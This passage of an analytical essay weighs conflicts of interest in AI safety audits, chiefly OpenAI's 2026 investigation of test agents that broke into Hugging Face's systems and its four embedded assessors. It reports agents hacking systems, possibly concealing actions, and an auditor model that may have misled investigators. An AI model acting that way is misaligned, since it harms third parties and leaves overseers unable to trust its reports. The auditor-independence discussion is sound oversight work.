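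The two sides may also exaggerate because they expect a compromise, much as the advisers in the coin experiment may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. The side more willing to exaggerate would then have more influence on the result.

People who disagree on one question can have the same interest in another. Someone with shares in a developer and someone who warns about AI catastrophes may disagree about whether a model is safe to release. But both could gain from a finding that the model is extremely capable, as Leicht's argument about alarming reports suggests. Putting one of each on a team would not correct an exaggerated estimate of the model's abilities.

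Opposed evaluators are probably most useful when the team is collecting evidence. A critic will look for attacks that someone friendly to the developer wouldn't think of, and the friendly evaluator will notice when a test is unrealistic. The appointer could have them agree on the tests in advance. If they still disagreed about the results, they could publish separate conclusions, and readers would learn more from those than from a compromise.

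Giving a mixed team a narrow question would also help. Two people with opposite views about AI may agree on whether a safeguard blocked a particular attack, even if they cannot agree on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verifiers should not decide for themselves which risks need regulation, partly to ease concerns about ideological capture. They list political and ideological conflicts among the problems that need more research.

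A mixed team still needs the screening rules. Adding a shareholder in a rival to balance a shareholder in the developer would give the team two people who could profit from the finding. Differences in training, methods and general opinions balance a team better because they can improve the tests without giving anyone a financial reason to distort them.

### AI auditors that share a model with the system they check

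Evaluators increasingly use AI agents for part of their work. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face incident to agents that were often unreliable. An AI agent has no shares or career to create a conflict of interest, but it can make the same mistakes as the system it is checking, especially if both run on the same model.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the independence of an audit from 0 to 3 on each of control, substrate and evidence. Control means who appoints and pays the auditor. A company that reviews itself gets 0, a separate organisation that the company pays gets 2, and an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. Substrate is their term for the components that an AI auditor shares with the audited system, such as the model, its training data and its safeguards. Evidence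 gets a low grade if the audited company could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. For example, if a regulator chose and paid the auditor, but the auditor's AI tool was the model under audit, the audit could get 3 for control and 0 overall. This grade is cautious. It doesn't measure how many faults the audit will find, and an audit with one poor grade can still be useful.

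Auditors that run on the same model as the system they check can miss the same problems it does. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, and AI auditors look for fraudulent ones it missed. The agent and the auditors all run on one model, which cannot detect 10% of fraudulent invoices. Each of them also misses 20% of the rest, independently of the others. With one auditor, 13.6% of the fraudulent invoices get past both it and the agent. With three, just over 10% still get through, and adding more auditors cannot bring that below 10%.

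Now suppose the company uses a single auditor that runs on an unrelated model. This auditor also misses 28% of fraudulent invoices, but independently of the agent, so only 7.8% get past both. That is fewer than with any number of auditors that share the agent's model. The result depends on the size of the shared blind spot. If it covered only 1% of the invoices, and each system missed half of the rest, a large team of auditors that share the agent's model would do much better than one unrelated auditor.

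AI models used as auditors may not be independent of each other, even if they come from different companies. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided the equivalent of roughly two independent votes. Under the formula for effective team size, this implies an error correlation of about 0.44. The models may have been trained on similar data, or some of the questions may have been hard for all of them.

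Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how well a conventional internal audit would work if it combined a human team, a second AI agent from the same model family and logs from the AI provider. In their model, such an audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This estimate assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have causes it shares with the first, and that the internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault. The result is a reason to measure how often auditors and audited systems fail together, but it doesn't yet show that most audits of this kind miss 94% of detectable faults.

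Using a rival developer's model to check a system can bring back a conflict of interest. The two models may share fewer mistakes, but the rival controls the tool and could benefit from a severe finding. The evaluator could reduce this problem by running a model with publicly available weights on its own computers, so that no developer could change it during the audit, though such a model might be less capable than the one it was checking.

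The evaluator can also plant faults in the records and count how many the AI auditor finds. This would give some evidence about the auditor's blind spots before anyone relied on it, though only for the kinds of fault the evaluator thought to plant. For the most important findings, a person should repeat the check without using the AI auditor's conclusions. The person would share none of the model's components, although some faults might be hard for both to detect.

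## Two appointments at OpenAI in 2026, tested

The public record is detailed enough to test two appointments that OpenAI made in 2026. In the summer it invited outsiders to investigate an accident, and in November it named four organisations to examine its safety work from the inside. The jury rules help decide whether the evaluators' ties should have disqualified them. It also matters whether OpenAI could have found someone less conflicted, and how much of the choosing it did itself.

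### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is a Redwood researcher who was working under contract to METR. On 29 July the three agreed with OpenAI on an investigation that would include two days at its offices. OpenAI later invited them back for two more two-day visits. Six days is still short by the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

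The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for running its models. They also disclosed that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that these considerations affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

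OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents had concealed their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That is a fair question, though a "yes" would move some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

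The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California later sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court has yet to test that claim, and the investigators could not have confirmed or refuted it within their agreed scope.

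OpenAI also supplied the evidence. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. After they noted that their data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 records of the agents' activity at random and looked for each one in the transcripts. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

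Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had AI agents do much of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, though about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a different model. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the investigation would score poorly on substrate even if nobody doubted the three investigators.

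The publication terms were better than those METR had received in June. When METR (2026) evaluated Sol that month, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. The published report opens with a statement that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

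### Whether the investigators should have been disqualified

Nobody has shown actual bias in the three investigators. One of them called the incident "a major warning shot" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but the post came after the investigation and may simply reflect the evidence. The admission about working relationships is more concerning. If a prospective juror said that wanting to stay on good terms with the defendant would affect how she worded the verdict, a judge would at least question her further. But the investigators' admission concerns the drafting, and the published report is unflattering to OpenAI.

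None of the ties they disclosed would lead a court to presume bias. An appointer would still have had to ask each of them whether they owned shares in OpenAI or had close friends there.

METR's need for OpenAI's cooperation does support inferable bias towards leniency. METR and Redwood also had reasons to lean towards severity, though the opposing interests need not cancel out. METR had already warned about unauthorised operations by agents inside AI companies, so a severe finding would help to prove it right. Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving links it to donors who own part of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

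METR's June evaluation of Sol is a smaller concern, because METR had mainly measured which software tasks Sol could complete, and Sol played a minor part in the incident. If METR had vouched for Sol's good behaviour, it would have been judging its own work in August.

OpenAI might have found a less conflicted substitute for some of the work. UK AISI, for example, doesn't need fees or donations, though it too relies on developers to cooperate. A computer security firm could have examined the break-in, but OpenAI had left the security questions out. Few experts were available to examine the agents' reasoning, and the work was somewhat urgent, so OpenAI has a reasonable claim of necessity there. That claim would be stronger if OpenAI had published a record of whom else it considered, though no rule required it to.

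The weakest part of the appointment is that OpenAI chose the investigators, the period and, at first, the transcripts. The investigators' main leverage was that they could tell the public what was missing. This seems to have worked, since OpenAI produced the larger set of transcripts after they pointed out the gaps.

### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI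 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in an open letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

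OpenAI rejects this account. It said on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the statement, which doesn't specify the breach. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the allegation was that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

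Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has kept its evidence private and the researchers have their own reputations to defend. Either way, the dismissals could make it harder for evaluators to get information, because employees who believe Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator. Balesni said former colleagues were already afraid to speak. Written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would help, and would also protect OpenAI from employees who do leak its secrets.

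Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but METR was among the four assessors that OpenAI named in November.

### The four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

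| Assessor | Task and access | Duration | Publication | Payment or other tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, using selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact | Usually asks for a market fee |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using versions of the model and records from that run | No end date reported | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Refuses developers' money but accepts free credits |
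| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, using selected models, results and documents | Six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Hopes to do a second assessment |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, with "deep access" | No end date reported | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

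OpenAI also approves each member of the research teams "in many cases", according to Mother Jones. Neither that article nor NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says what OpenAI is paying the assessors, if anything.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo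 found no other evidence, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions.

### What critics and OpenAI say

Critics say this is not the access Altman promised. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees therefore can't use this route to raise a concern privately, and after October some may be reluctant to use any other route.

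The assessments are also narrow. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a central task of an audit.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step but says that truly independent scrutiny requires an employee's level of access, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*.

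Some of the critics have a stake in the matter. Korbak had just lost his job at OpenAI, and Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright. But the limits they object to appear in OpenAI's and the assessors' own announcements, so readers can see without trusting the critics that the assessors have less access than an employee.

### Testing the four assessors

Nobody has produced evidence of actual bias in any of the assessors. The ties that might support implied or inferable bias differ a lot.

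Goodfire has the most unusual conflict of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If a sale were pending, Goodfire's owners could lose a lot of money by displeasing OpenAI, and an appointer should presume bias. Having declined, Goodfire is more like someone who has turned down a job at OpenAI, which suggests some independence. But OpenAI could make another offer, so inferable bias fits better. The conflict matters little while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find faults, which is close to red-teaming. It would matter much more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as proof that its models were safe. Goodfire could remove most of the concern by promising not to sell itself to OpenAI for a few years.

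Apollo's possible fee matters because Apollo is small. Six people working for four months would take up 10% to 13% of a year's work for an organisation of 15 to 20 people. If OpenAI pays a market rate, the contract could approach the 10% or 15% thresholds that other professions use. Apollo has also done research with OpenAI before, although experts often have such ties.

Transluce and METR both have a reason to think about the next assessment while they write up the first. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week assessment with a second in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access. METR's second assessment depends on agreeing a scope with OpenAI. OpenAI could withdraw or shrink the later work after a harsh report, even if it has no plans to do so. That supports a finding of inferable bias, though METR's past criticism of developers is some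 evidence that it can resist the pressure.

Choosing different organisations would probably not have helped much. Few others have the skills, and any replacement would also have needed OpenAI's permission to see unreleased models. But OpenAI had no accident to deal with this time, so it could have removed some of the conflicts of interest without replacing anyone. It could have settled the terms of the later assessments before the first ones began, and paid any fees through a fund it didn't control.

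OpenAI also kept more control over selection than it needed. It has good reasons to screen visitors for security risks, but it could also use its power to approve team members to keep out a known critic. It could avoid that suspicion by giving someone outside the company written reasons for each rejection. Doing the same when it chooses which employees an assessor can speak to would also help, since an assessor who hears only from those employees may miss a colleague who disagrees with them.

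### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic made its pledge to embed evaluators before OpenAI did, and its first appointment raises a more obvious financial conflict of interest. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is embedding staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this directly. It defended the arrangement by citing the urgency of the work, and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

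Because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools, it resembles the consultant in *Commonwealth Coatings*. Faculty's staff may have no part in those sales, but their employer does. An appointer applying the jury rules would at least treat this as inferable bias and look for someone else. Anthropic had an alternative for some of the work, because METR and other non-profits were planning self-funded pilots of embedded evaluation.

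Later, in October, Anthropic gave METR's staff access closer to an employee's than anything in OpenAI's announcement. That month METR also published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. But Anthropic still chose its evaluators and kept some power to redact their findings.

METR now depends on both companies for access. The FDA studies are somewhat reassuring, because the clearest bias appeared among advisers with ties to only one company. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its need for good relations with developers has already made it wary of comparing them.

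According to a Financial Express opinion article by a start-up investor, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish key findings free of editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The investor proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what would be dangerous to publish. The public version would record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. This would let a developer protect real secrets without deciding for itself which findings count as secret.
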